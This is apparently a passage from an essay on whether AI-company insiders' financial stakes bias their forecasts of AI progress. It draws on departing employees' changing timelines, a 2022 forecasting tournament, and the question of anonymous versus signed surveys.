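If financial stakes lead people to forecast earlier dates, their dates should become later when they give up those stakes. The best-known test is Daniel Kokotajlo, who published a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress in August 2021, joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in 2024. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of the family's wealth, though OpenAI later backed down. In 2025, Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, another scenario of rapid progress. Kokotajlo's dates moved later only when progress seemed to have slowed, well after the decision to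 risk the shares.

Others who left AI companies hold differing views. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away but revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI in 2024 and wrote two months later that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, though he then started an investment fund that bets on AI. Andrej Karpathy, who left OpenAI the same year, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun argued for years while working at Meta that language models would never lead to human-level AI, and he now runs a company trying a different method.

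These cases show that people can still forecast early dates after losing their stake, and can forecast late dates while holding one. They don't show how common either is. People who leave and then talk about timelines often left because they feared fast progress. A proper test would record employees' forecasts when a company hires them, while their shares gain value, and after they leave, then compare these with forecasts from similar people the company didn't hire. No one seems to have published such a study.

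The 2022 tournament partly tested whether specialists' knowledge makes their forecasts more accurate. Specialists gave a probability of 25% to what happened and superforecasters gave 10%, so people closer to AI did better. But anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have looked accurate on those questions, just as the extremist in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues looked accurate whenever the outcome was extreme. Researchers need questions on which progress disappointed to tell knowledge from enthusiasm, and few of the tournament's AI questions were of that kind. Inside knowledge also doesn't lead insiders to agree. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions about timelines from the same data.

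Researchers have done the least work on whether insiders forecast differently in public than they do anonymously. The median dates in surveys of AI authors are about twenty years later than the executives' dates, but that comparison is between different people. Asking one company's staff the same question, and having a randomly chosen half sign their answers, would show whether being identified changes their answers. Anthropic's productivity polls seem to have offered little anonymity, since staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, the company's messaging system, where colleagues can normally see who reacted.
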